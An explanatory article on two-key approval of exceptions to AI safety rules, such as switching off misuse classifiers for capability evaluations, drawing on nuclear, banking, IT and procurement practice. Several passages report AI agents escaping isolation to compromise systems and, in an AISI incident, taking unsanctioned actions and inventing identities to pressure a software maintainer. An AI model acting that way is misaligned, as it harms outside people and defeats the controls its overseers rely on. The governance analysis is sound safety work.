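# Two-key approval of exceptions to AI safety rules: advance grants, limited use and expiry

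## What two-key exception approval is

Two-key exception approval is a procedure by which an organisation lets people depart from an internal rule without repealing it. A higher body, such as a safety committee, approves a class of departures in advance and fixes who may make them, for what purpose, how often and until when. Each time someone wants to use that permission, a lower officer decides whether to allow the departure. Neither approval has any effect without the other. The procedure is particularly useful to organisations that build or test advanced AI systems, because they rely heavily on internal safety rules and cannot do some of their safety testing while every rule applies.

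"Two-key exception approval" is a convenient label. No established standard appears to exist under that name, and no AI developer has published a policy describing the whole design. Its parts exist separately in company security manuals and administrative law, and a British surveillance statute comes fairly close to the whole design.

An *exception* is a recorded permission to depart from a rule that stays in force for everyone else. A *grant* is advance approval of a class of exceptions by the higher body, called the *granting authority*. It has a scope, limits and an end date, and does not by itself permit any departure from the rule. The *invoking authority* is the officer who decides whether to issue a particular exception under the grant. A *key* is an approval that an exception needs to take effect. The design does not require physical or cryptographic keys, though an organisation could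 build the check into its software.

### Why a safety rule needs exceptions

The best-known argument against refusing all exceptions comes from American broadcasting law, in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. WAIT was a Chicago station that had to go silent at sunset because the Federal Communications Commission reserved its frequency at night for stations reaching sparsely populated areas with no local radio. The station proposed an antenna that would beam its signal away from those areas and asked the Commission to waive the rule. The Commission refused, partly because the proposal would break the rule.

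The court found that reason empty, since every request for a waiver involves a violation. When considering a waiver, the regulator assumes the general rule is valid and decides only whether the rule's purpose requires applying it in that case. Judge Leventhal, who wrote the opinion, argued that exceptions protect rules: "The limited safety valve permits a more rigorous adherence to an effective regulation." A rule is more likely to fail altogether if the regulator takes no account of hardship, or of cases where the rule defeats its own purpose. Leventhal also required the regulator to grant waivers under a stated standard, never by whim. Lawyers cite the case for the value of exceptions, but Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought this one plainly unjustified. By his reading of WAIT's own application, the station would have interfered with reception across some 70,700 square miles, home to more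 than two million people.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also considered the drawbacks of exceptions. Its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) accepts that general rules sometimes fit a situation badly and that emergencies can make compliance impossible, but warns that excusing some parties and not others can be biased or appear so. Its recommendations include written standards, equal treatment of similar cases and a clear announcement of how long each waiver lasts. Both documents concern public agencies. The legal duties do not carry over to a company, which answers to no court for refusing its own staff an exception, but most of the reasoning about how rules survive still applies. Ordinary companies act on that reasoning. The software company GitLab, for example, discourages exceptions in its *Security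 and Technology Policy Exception Process* but concedes that its standard tools will not suit every job.

The conflict is sharper in AI safety, because an exception may serve the same purpose as the rule. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A *misuse classifier* is an automated filter that checks such a model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous material, such as working malware. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find out how it fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks commonly call for an evaluation of a model's capabilities before any safeguards are added, and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards, often drawing on red-teaming. An evaluator who leaves the classifiers on during the capability evaluation measures them along with the model. If they block a request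 for an exploit, the evaluator learns little about whether the model could have written one.

Developers therefore do switch safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside evaluators work with reduced safeguards so that they can measure capability accurately, and Anthropic elsewhere describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Reducing safeguards is also risky. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts internal tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers would not know what their models can do if such tests were banned, but blanket permission would let people use the most dangerous configuration without anyone's approval.

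### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer has a rule that misuse classifiers stay on whenever a frontier model runs. On day 0, its safety committee issues a grant that allows safety evaluations with the classifiers off. The grant covers one named team, working on named model versions in an isolated environment. It ends on day 90 and allows at most 10 exceptions, each lasting at most 14 days. The head of evaluations must approve each exception.

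Here the committee is the granting authority and the head of evaluations is the invoking authority. The team, the model versions, the purpose, the environment and the numbers make up the *scope*, meaning the people, systems, purposes, conditions and quantities that the grant covers. The isolated environment is both a condition of the grant and a *compensating control*, a substitute safeguard that the organisation requires while the normal one is off. Anthropic's guidance to outside evaluators similarly makes a hardened sandbox with no internet access the default for cyber evaluations.

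*Expiry* is the end of a grant or exception at a preset time, such as day 90, or on a preset condition. *Revocation* is the early withdrawal of either by a decision, for instance if the committee learns on day 50 that the environment leaks. An exception may still be running when its grant ends. For example, a 14-day exception that the head of evaluations issues on day 85 is due to end on day 99, nine days after the grant expires. The *cascade* is the effect of the grant's end on such an exception. A *run-off* is a limited period in which the exception may continue after the grant ends.

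These limits are looser than they seem. Ten exceptions of 14 days each add up to 140 days, but the grant lasts only 90. The team could use six full-length exceptions in a row and a seventh of six days to run models without classifiers for the entire grant, with three exceptions left over and no limit breached. Under these limits, only the head of evaluations could prevent this, by refusing to approve an exception. The committee could also set tighter limits, such as five exceptions of seven days each, which would cap the total at 35 days.

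### Four ways to decide on exceptions

The developer's committee in the example could instead have kept every decision for itself, left them all to the head of evaluations, or permanently exempted the team from the rule. The table compares these options with the class grant by how long the team waits, how much the decider knows about the case, and how firmly anyone restrains the team.

| Arrangement | Delay | Knowledge of the facts | Restraint |
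|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approves every case | Up to a full meeting cycle, each time | Second-hand, from the written request | Strong, as long as members have time to read closely |
| The head of evaluations approves alone | Hours or days | First-hand | Weak, since the person who needs the tests also permits them |
| Standing exemption | None | Nobody examines the case | None after the first decision |
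| Class grant, then approval of each case | One wait for the committee, then hours or days | The committee knows the class, the head knows the case | Depends on the limits and on the head's willingness to refuse |

When the most senior body decides every case, requests have to wait for its next meeting. Under Weber State University's *Policy Exception* procedure, the information security office meets once a month, typically on the first Thursday, to consider the requests it has received. A team that filed its request the day after a meeting would wait about four weeks or more, at least twice as long as the longest evaluation in the example. The committee could meet more often, but its most senior people would then spend their time on routine requests and would probably read them with less care.

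A distant approver also depends on paperwork. The Indiana Office of Technology's *Exceptions Management Policy* requires anyone who asks for an exception to identify the exact provision or sentence at issue, the business justification, the risks and the compensating controls. The form is sensible, but a committee learns from it only what the requester knew and thought to write down. The committee will not learn from it that the engineer who normally checks the sandbox is away this week.

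The head of evaluations would know that, and can also judge whether a proposed test needs the classifiers off at all and answer the same afternoon. But the same person is responsible for getting evaluations finished. Even in good faith, someone who sees the value of each test every day and almost never sees an accident will tend to approve. Having several teams with separate heads also creates the inconsistency ACUS warns about, as one head permits what another refuses.

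Some organisations avoid the choice by sorting decisions by severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises NVIDIA's scheme for assessing the risk of its models, in which a business unit leader approves the assessment at the second-highest risk level and an independent committee approves it at the highest. The scheme covers models, not exceptions to rules, but the same approach would carry over to exceptions. It reserves the committee's attention for the worst cases but requires trusting whoever assigns the risk level.

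A standing exemption avoids delay, but it can remain in place after the facts that justified it have changed, because nothing prompts anyone to review it. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes an example. AISI's standard practice was to run cyber tests with open internet access and the developers' misuse classifiers off. In July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it concluded that it did not revisit that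 judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Internet access is no longer the default, and staff must now justify it.

This is good evidence of how a permission becomes outdated, but weaker evidence that case-by-case approval would have prevented the incident, because other things went wrong too. Some task prompts were misconfigured, and nobody was monitoring the runs with tools built for the purpose. AISI also says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, and an approver with the same expectations might well have approved every run. A second approval would have provided a regular occasion to reconsider the permission, but could not have guaranteed the right decision.

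The class grant is meant to keep local decisions fast while leaving the outer limits to someone with less at stake in the result. The closest legal parallel is in the UK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, in provisions that took effect on 14 October 2024. They govern the intelligence services' use of large datasets about individuals who have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, for example because it is already widely public. Ordinarily, the head of a service, or someone acting for the head, may authorise keeping such a dataset only if a Judicial Commissioner, an independent judicial overseer, approves the decision. But a Commissioner can instead approve a whole category of datasets, and the service may then authorise keeping any dataset in that category without going back to the Commissioner.

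The official must still decide, for each dataset, that it meets the low-privacy test, that the service needs it, that the intrusion is proportionate and that approved arrangements for storing it securely are in place. For the category, the Commissioner reviews only whether every dataset that would fall within it meets the low-privacy test. An official who has doubts about a particular dataset can still ask the Commissioner. The parallel is imperfect because these are statutory powers and not exceptions to an internal rule, the service itself draws up the category that the Commissioner approves, and the provisions set no maximum number of datasets, whereas the committee in the example allows only ten exceptions. Still, legislators found the split workable enough to write into the Act for a sensitive subject.

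Unlike the other arrangements, the class grant requires the committee to describe, on day 0, cases it has not seen. If the committee defines the class narrowly, the team will keep coming back for new grants and lose most of the time saved. If it defines the class broadly, the head of evaluations ends up deciding almost alone, while the decisions still appear to have the committee's approval.

### Two approvals of two different things

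The phrase "two keys" usually brings to mind two officers turning keys at the same moment. This is one form of *dual control*, any arrangement in which one person cannot complete a sensitive act alone. Dual control has a long history in security and finance, and AI developers use it too. Anthropic, for example, requires two-party authorisation for access to model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. In such a system, both people approve the same act. In GitLab's exception process, the requester's department and the policy's owner also consider the same request, though they approve it one after the other.

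In two-key exception approval, the committee and the head of evaluations make different decisions. On day 0 the committee decides whether this team should ever run these models without classifiers and, if so, under what conditions and how much. On day 30 the head decides whether one proposed evaluation falls within the grant, whether the environment is sealed that day and whether the result is worth the risk. This is still dual control in the broad sense, because neither can authorise an exception alone. But only the head reviews the individual case, so if the head misjudges the state of the sandbox on day 30, the committee won't catch the mistake unless the organisation adds a separate check.

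The division of questions also determines what each party may approve. Suppose that on day 40 the team wants to test a model version that the developer finished on day 35. The grant covers only the versions it names, and this is not one of them, so the team needs a new decision from the committee even if the head of evaluations is certain that the test is safe and useful. On day 41 the team proposes a test in the approved environment on a version that the grant does name, and the grant still has unused exceptions. The head refuses because the test would give the same result with the classifiers running, so the classifiers stay on despite the committee's approval.

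## Two-person approval in security and finance

Most established forms of dual control involve two people in the same act, either together or one shortly after the other. The US Air Force does not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon, and a payment that a bank clerk enters waits until a colleague releases it. Approving a class of acts in advance and deciding on each use later is less common, but IT departments and US government buyers both have versions of it. One of the practices most similar to the two-key design has no second approval. Where there is a second approver, how much an AI developer can learn from the practice depends on whether that person exercises judgement or only completes a procedure.

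### Two people at the same act

The Air Force calls its rule the Two-Person Concept, though most people know it as the two-man rule. According to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, a web page about the 2013 version, the rule aims to prevent anyone working alone from doing something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon or its critical components. In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce this. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes two keys so far apart that one person cannot turn both within the short interval required.

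A two-key lock does not serve its purpose if a crew member turns a key whenever a colleague asks, so the US Air Force also set conditions on the people. Its instruction required each team member to be certified under a personnel reliability programme, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person in a restricted zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing.

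The second crew member checks whether the first is following an authorised procedure correctly. A 2014 US Department of Defense (DoD) manual requires measures to prevent any deliberate launch except on emergency war orders or at the direction of a competent authority. The second person therefore guards against an unauthorised launch but has no say in whether an authorised one is wise. The head of evaluations in the worked example has a wider job and may refuse a test that the grant plainly allows.

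DoD (2024) requires each nuclear weapon system to have safety rules that higher authorities have formally approved in advance. Those rules prescribe how crews must work and do not include a class of exceptions that a crew can choose to use.

The two-person rule lets one person act alone when an emergency immediately threatens personnel or the security of a weapon. The President and the Bomb notes that war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. The drafters foresaw that people might falsely claim urgency on this basis and ruled it out. A safety committee could do the same in a grant, for instance by stating that a product launch date never makes an evaluation urgent.

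Payment companies apply dual control to cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that protect card data. WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* reproduces the relevant requirement from version 4.0.1 of their common rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). When staff handle cleartext (unencrypted) keys by hand, the standard requires *split knowledge*, so that no one person knows the whole key, and dual control, so that no one person can carry out an operation with it.

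Cutting a key into two parts does not meet the requirement, because each part makes the whole key easier to find. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, but someone who holds half of the bits has to search only the 2^64 possible values of the other half, about 18 billion billion times fewer. A sound method gives each person a component as long as the key itself. Component A is random. Component B has a 1 wherever the key and A differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the key is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101. Combining A and B in the same way restores the key. A alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is some B that would produce it. B alone also reveals nothing, because A is random.

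This gives a strong guarantee that both people take part, but no guarantee that either considers whether the operation is a good idea.

An AI developer could adopt the technical enforcement without bringing both parties together each time. The committee would digitally sign the grant once, and the head of evaluations would sign each exception. The software that runs the model would switch the classifiers off only after checking both signatures, the dates and the number of exceptions already used. Neither the committee nor the head could then disable the classifiers alone. An engineer who administers that software might still be able to, so the developer would also have to restrict changes to it.

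### One person prepares, another releases

In banking, *maker-checker* means that one employee, the maker, enters a transaction, such as a payment, and a second employee, the checker, compares it with the customer's instruction before releasing or rejecting it. The software stops makers from releasing their own entries. Banks often also require a more senior checker for larger payments.

Unlike the nuclear crew member, the checker examines a finished record and can compare the maker's figures with an independent document. A checker who looks at the screen alone can judge only whether the entry seems plausible. Some systems therefore make the checker retype the amount or account number, and release the payment only if the two entries match.

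A good checker uses judgement to catch a wrong account number or a suspicious instruction, but ordinarily has no say in whether the customer should make the payment. Senior staff decide who may release which amounts, but in doing so they assign authority and do not exempt anyone from a rule.

Two-key exception approval can use maker-checker at both levels. An evaluator writes the request for a test, naming the model version, the dates and the environment, and the head of evaluations then decides on it. If the head wrote the request, nobody else would check those details at that stage, and a wrong version number could take the test outside the grant unnoticed. Someone also has to draft the grant before the committee can approve it, and the drafter should not be the only person who reads it closely.

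### The principles behind these practices

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the general principle *separation of privilege* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on the design of secure computers. They argued that if a lock needs two keys, different people or organisations can hold them, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples included bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons, but they extended the principle to any situation in which access depends on two or more conditions.

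On that wider reading, the keyholders can answer different questions on different days, so a committee's grant followed by a head's approval qualifies. But requiring two approvals protects against a single failure only where either one alone would have blocked the act, and the committee's grant cannot block a pointless test within its scope.

David Clark and David Wilson described a related principle from accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses care most about preventing fraud and error in their records, and that they do this partly through *separation of duty*, which means splitting an operation into parts and assigning them to different people. In a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who invents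 a purchase then has to explain why no goods arrived. The control works because the employees see different evidence, and in this respect it resembles two-key approval more closely than the nuclear rule does.

Clark and Wilson also wanted to keep people who certify a type of transaction from carrying it out. By the same reasoning, a committee member who votes for a grant should not later stand in for the head of evaluations and issue exceptions under it. Because people can still collude, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for some operations, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

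Small organisations may not have enough people for two-person approval. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, is based on the premise that two authorised people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. It requires agencies that cannot separate the roles to use compensating controls, such as closer auditing. A young AI company would have this problem if the only engineer who understood its sandbox also ran the evaluations. An outside reviewer who read the logs afterwards would be a weaker safeguard than a second approver, but better than nothing.

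The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists both principles as separate controls in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, Revision 5). The dual authorization control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain commands. The accompanying guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Each organisation decides which commands the control covers, so a developer could adopt AC-3(2) in full and still let one person switch off a misuse classifier.

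NIST's guidance on dual authorization in emergencies appears to have become more cautious. Tenable's *AC-3(2)* contains what looks like the older wording, under which organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. Under Revision 5, organisations consider beforehand the risk that dual authorization would pose in such a situation, so an emergency no longer automatically removes the need for a second approver.

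AC-5, the control on separation of duties, includes guidance that security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. AU-9(5), described in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Both controls matter for exceptions because the limits in a grant are only as reliable as the log. If the head of evaluations could delete an entry, the team could run an eleventh exception under a limit of ten without the log showing it.

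### Standard changes in IT

None of the practices described so far involves approving a class of acts in advance and then deciding on each act later. IT departments take the first of these steps for routine work. In ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, a *standard change* is a low-risk, well-understood change that an organisation has authorised in advance. Installing an approved program on an employee's laptop is a typical example.

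Under ITIL 4 (2019), staff may carry out a documented procedure as often as they need to without further authorisation once a *change authority*, the person or group responsible for authorising changes, has assessed and approved it as it would any other change. The organisation repeats the risk assessment only if someone modifies the procedure.

Individual uses within the approved class therefore have no approver of their own. An employee's manager may have to agree to pay for the software, but that is a budget decision, not a second review of the risk. The main limit is the documented procedure. The definition includes no end date or maximum number of uses, although an organisation can add both.

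The arrangement works because the cases are alike. By the five-hundredth installation, the IT department has good evidence about what happens, and an approver would have almost nothing to decide. Evaluations of frontier models are different because a team can follow the same steps on a model with new capabilities. AISI's standing practice of allowing internet access in cyber tests became outdated in this way as the models improved.

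Advance approval with no second decision would suit switching the classifiers back on much better than switching them off. Switching them back on returns the system to its normal state, so any member of the evaluation team should be able to do it at once, without finding the head or waiting for the committee.

### Class deviations in US federal procurement

US federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). A departure from it, such as leaving a required clause out of a contract, is a *deviation*. An *individual deviation* affects one contract action, and a *class deviation* affects more than one. Under FAR's *Subpart 1.4* (2026), as codified at March 2026, the head of an agency may ordinarily authorise an individual deviation. At civilian agencies other than NASA, the head may also authorise class deviations or delegate that power, though no lower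 than the head of a contracting activity. The approving official must first consult the chair of an interagency council, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

At the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, *Subpart 501.4* lets the head of a contracting activity approve individual deviations but reserves class deviations for the agency's senior procurement executive. A class deviation expires after 12 months unless it specifies another period or someone extends it. GSA also forbids using deviations to defeat approval requirements. An AI developer would want the same prohibition, because a grant that let the team skip the head's approval would end two-person approval.

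An individual deviation is a separate approval for a single case, not the second stage of a class deviation. Whether anyone makes a second decision under a class deviation depends on how the approving official words the deviation.

A notice from GSA (2014) describes an exception with a real second stage of approval. The procurement executive signed a class deviation, valid for five years, that allowed contracting officers to authorise contractors working on a time-and-materials or labour-hour basis to buy ancillary supplies and services through government channels. Contracting officers could then decide whether to give that authorisation. The notice gives no criteria for that decision, however, so an officer might have treated it as a formality.

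DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* has required the department's contracting officers to use a rewritten Part 1 of the FAR in place of the codified text since 1 February 2026. The deviation has no fixed end date and lasts until someone rescinds it or the new text enters the regulations.

DoD's document is part of a rewrite of the entire FAR. The law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that the FAR Council, the group of senior officials who issue the regulation, began the rewrite in 2025 with model class deviations, which virtually all federal agencies adopted. The first proposed rules followed in June 2026 and, according to the Office of Management and Budget, OMB (2026), begin to embed those reforms in the FAR. A deviation that nearly every agency has adopted is in practice a new rule.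 Similarly, a developer that issued a grant covering all its teams and models would be changing its safety policy, and should do so through its procedure for amending that policy.

FAR's rewritten *Part 1* (2025) also moves some approvals to a higher level. A class deviation specific to one agency needs the FAR Council's approval, unless the agency is carrying out an executive or statutory direction of its own. The Council has five business days to answer, or 24 hours if the request is urgent, and the agency may proceed if the Council does not answer in time.

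That default is defensible in purchasing, where delay has a cost and an agency can often correct a bad contract, but it would be dangerous for safety exceptions. An overworked committee would approve by default the requests it had no time to read, and these might well be the most complicated ones. In a two-key process, the rule should stay in force if either authority does not respond.

Under DoD's rules, the senior procurement executives of the Army, Navy and Air Force may approve class deviations themselves, but any that would impose significant costs on contractors or extend to requirements set by statute must go to a central DoD office. Every request must state how long the deviation should last and whether the same one has been approved before, so the approver can see when a supposedly temporary need keeps coming back.

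### Class findings, the closest match in procurement

A closer parallel to the grant in the FAR is the *determination and findings*, a written approval that an official must sign before an agency takes certain contract actions. It states the decision and the facts or reasons that support it. Under the rewritten FAR, it ordinarily covers one action, but an official can sign one for a class of actions, such as purchases that need essentially identical justification. The findings must support either the class as a whole or each action in it, and the document must state an expiry date. The contracting officer must then ensure that each action falls within the scope of the approval.

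For example, an official might sign a class determination on 1 January that covers purchases of one type of radio until 31 December. A contracting officer who wants to buy some in June confirms that they are the right type and that the approval is still in force, but does not have to justify the whole class again. If the officer sends a solicitation to bidders in late December, the authority continues until the agency awards the resulting contract, even if that happens in February.

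The contracting officer must check that each purchase falls within the scope of the approval, which is fairly mechanical. But the approval does not oblige the officer to buy anything, and the FAR gives contracting officers wide latitude in business judgement, so the second decision is more than a formality. The rules on class determinations do not, however, require the officer to record why a particular purchase is worthwhile. A safety process should require such a record, because a reviewer could not otherwise tell whether the head of evaluations had weighed the risk of a test or had only confirmed that the grant covered it.

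A class determination also differs from a grant in that it satisfies a rule that demands approval, whereas a grant allows people to depart from a rule. The FAR permits reasonable variations in a class determination's estimated quantities or prices unless the document provides otherwise. A small rise in the price of radios hardly affects the reasons for buying them, but a small update to a model could give it abilities that the committee never considered. A grant should therefore cover a changed version only if the committee has expressly included it.

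### Features that carry over to AI exceptions

The table shows who approves what in each practice and which features an AI developer could use. GSA's 2014 deviation and DoD's 2026 deviation have separate rows because only GSA's leaves contracting officers a choice.

| Practice | Approval in advance | Approval of each act | Nature of the second approval | What carries over to AI exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
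| Two-Person Concept | Senior officials approve the safety rules | Two crew members act together | Judgement about correctness, not merit | Approvers able to spot a mistake, and a narrow definition of emergency |
| Split knowledge and dual control of keys | None for the particular operation | Two custodians take part | A formality, but one that nobody can skip | Technical enforcement, so that one person cannot disable a safeguard |
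| Maker-checker | Senior staff set limits by amount | The checker releases what the maker entered | Judgement about accuracy | A ban on approving one's own request |
| Standard change | The change authority approves a procedure | Nobody | None | Advance approval for restoring a safeguard, not for removing one |
| GSA's 2014 class deviation | The senior procurement executive | A contracting officer | A choice, with no criteria in the notice | Senior approval of the class, local approval of the use, and an end date |
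| DoD's 2026 class deviation | A central DoD office | Nobody, since officers must comply | None | Very little, because it replaces the rule |
| Class determination and findings | An authorised official | A contracting officer | A compulsory scope check, plus business judgement | Written reasons for the class, a stated expiry date and a scope check on every use |

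## The advance grant: what the higher authority approves

A grant of exceptions to a safety rule needs careful drafting. After the safety committee signs the grant on day 0, it has no say in the individual tests unless it revokes the grant, and the head of evaluations decides anything the committee left vague.

### The grant in full

The table shows the grant from the worked example as the committee might sign it. M-1, M-2 and M-3 are three versions of one model. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so nobody can pass off a retrained model as an earlier version.

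| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rule affected | The rule that misuse classifiers stay on whenever a frontier model runs. All other rules still apply. |
| Purpose | To measure what a model can do, in safety evaluations that were on the evaluation register on day 0. |
| People | The eight members of the evaluation team named in Annex A. |
| Systems | Model versions M-1, M-2 and M-3, with the hashes and tools listed in Annex B. |
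| Conditions | Tests run only in the isolated environment, which has no internet access. An infrastructure engineer from outside the team checks the isolation on each day of testing. |
| Compensating controls | Software logs every action the model takes and halts the run if the model tries to open an outside connection. A team member watches each run. All outputs stay in the environment. |
| Quantity | At most 10 exceptions. Each covers one evaluation of one model version and lasts at most 14 days. |
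| Invoking authority | The head of evaluations. |
| Reporting | The head sends the committee a copy of each exception within one working day, and the results within a week of its end. |
| Start | Day 0. |
| End | Day 90. The head may issue no exceptions after that day. |
| Early end | The grant ends at once if a model reaches any system outside the environment, if anyone gives a model a tool that Annex B does not list, or if the head of evaluations leaves the post. |

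A condition has to be met before a test can start, while a compensating control has to make up for the missing safeguard until the test ends. In GitLab's example, a user receives administrator rights over a financially significant system, and the company might require audit logs and a review of that user's activity. These controls replace prevention with detection, as does the monitoring in the table. With the classifier off, the model can write a working exploit that the classifier would have blocked. Someone monitoring the test sees the exploit only after it is written, so the outputs also have to stay in the environment.

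The annex lists people by name, and no one should be added because of seniority. For systems that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the company's internal usage policy, though it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, not as a promise Anthropic makes alone.

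The 14-day limit can be shorter than a full evaluation because the team can design the tests and analyse the results with the classifiers on. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations, but that includes design and analysis. If a committee copied those four weeks into the grant, it would double the time without classifiers for little benefit.

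The early-end events are expiry conditions, so they take effect without anyone's decision. To choose them, the committee can ask what would have changed its mind on day 0. The EU chapter similarly requires a developer who justifies a model's risks to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Its examples of reasons to look again include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, and a near miss involving a similar model. The committee might well add such near misses to its list, since an escape at another company could show that its own sandbox is weaker than it thought.

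One line is still missing. The grant should also state what happens to an exception that is still running on day 90.

### The ceiling, and how a vague phrase raises it

The grant's ceiling is 140 *exception-days* (10 × 14), where one exception-day is one exception in force for one day. If the team used them all before day 90, an average of about 1.6 exceptions would be in force each day (140 ÷ 90).

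The number of exceptions in force at once could peak well above the average. The grant lets the head issue all ten on day 1, and ten evaluations would then run at once for two weeks. Eight people could not watch ten runs around the clock, so the compensating control would fail when the team relied on it most. A cap of two exceptions at a time would solve this and still let the team run all ten tests, because five rounds of two take only 70 days. The head could also issue all ten on day 90, and unless the grant cut them short, nearly all of the 140 exception-days would fall after the grant had ended.

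These figures are useful only if each exception covers a known amount of activity. Suppose the committee had allowed each exception to cover "one evaluation and related testing". That wording covers debugging the evaluation script, but it arguably also covers checking whether a new coding product works better without classifiers, or showing a customer what the unfiltered model can do. If the team attached four such tests to each evaluation, it would run 50 tests under ten exceptions. The total would still be 140 exception-days, and the committee's records would show a team within its limits. If the team needs the related testing only for debugging, the grant can instead permit "debugging the script for that evaluation, on the same model version and in the same environment".

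Ambiguous wording in a safety rule can lead to a dispute over whether a company followed it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes such a dispute over the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy, called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research once its cybersecurity risk was high. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It denied any violation, and California's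 Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have been right about what its drafters meant, but readers of the framework could not tell whether the safeguards applied to this model until the company explained the wording at the release. A committee that finds an ambiguity in a grant should settle it before the next exception, while nobody has a finished test to defend.

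### Defining a class that someone else can check

A good check on a class definition is whether a clerk with access to the company's records could decide if a proposed test belongs to the class without asking the person who wants to run it. "Low-risk tests" and "tests that need the classifiers off" both fail, because the requester would supply the judgment of risk or need. The grant in the table relies instead on facts that other people record, such as a hash in the model registry or an engineer's daily check. The date of a register entry matters too, because if the grant covered any evaluation on the register at the time of the request, the team could add an entry on day 40 and rely on it on day 41.

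With such a definition, a requester who is keen to run a test cannot enlarge the class by describing the test generously.

A list of model versions is easy to check but soon goes out of date. A committee could cover later versions by setting a measurable condition, and the European Commission's chapter offers a possible example. Under it, a developer may skip some duties by treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, if the new model meets several criteria. One is that it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Others depend on the developer's own view, such as whether it foresees any materially different way for the model to cause harm.

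The benchmark criterion would be useful in a grant if someone outside the evaluation team ran the benchmarks. A version that the developer finished on day 35 would qualify automatically if it scored no higher than M-3. The committee would still have to decide separately on a more capable version, which is the one the team most needs to test.

Some cases will remain unclear. M-2 might, for example, run with its approved hash but with ten times the computing power anyone had in mind on day 0. The safest default is to treat an unclear case as outside the grant until the committee answers, and then to write the answer into the grant so that it also binds the next requester. OpenAI followed a comparable rule on cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. On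 autonomy, OpenAI also lacked a definitive test, but it relied on substitute tests and expert opinion to conclude that the model fell short. The evidence on the two questions may have differed, but a grant should not let the people who want the exception choose the default.

### Why silence should rule out sub-delegation

The grant names the head of evaluations but no deputy. The head might go on leave on day 50 and ask the team's lead evaluator, who writes most of the requests, to handle them in the meantime. The same person would then request and approve exceptions, and the committee might not notice until it read the reports.

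Unless the grant explicitly allows delegation, everyone should assume that the head may not pass the decision on. The committee chose the head partly for their knowledge and partly because they are at least one step removed from the daily testing, and a substitute may lack both qualities. Wrongly assuming that delegation is forbidden also does less harm, since it only delays a test until the head returns, while wrongly assuming that it is allowed means classifiers are turned off without a proper second approval.

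Longer chains add a subtler problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each may pass on a request that looks acceptable without asking whether it still serves A's purpose. A committee that worried about internet access on day 0 may have explained this to the head in a meeting, but a deputy's deputy would have only the text.

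The paper is mainly about AI agents, and its warning applies if the head hands the work to one. The head can reasonably have an agent compare hashes, count the exceptions already used and summarise a request. But if the head then approves whatever the agent recommends, the agent has become the invoking authority without the committee's consent.

Absences are predictable, so the committee can deal with them in the grant. It might allow only one substitute, the deputy head of security, who knows the environment and has no evaluation deadlines to meet. It might also require a record of whether the usual approver or the substitute approved each exception.

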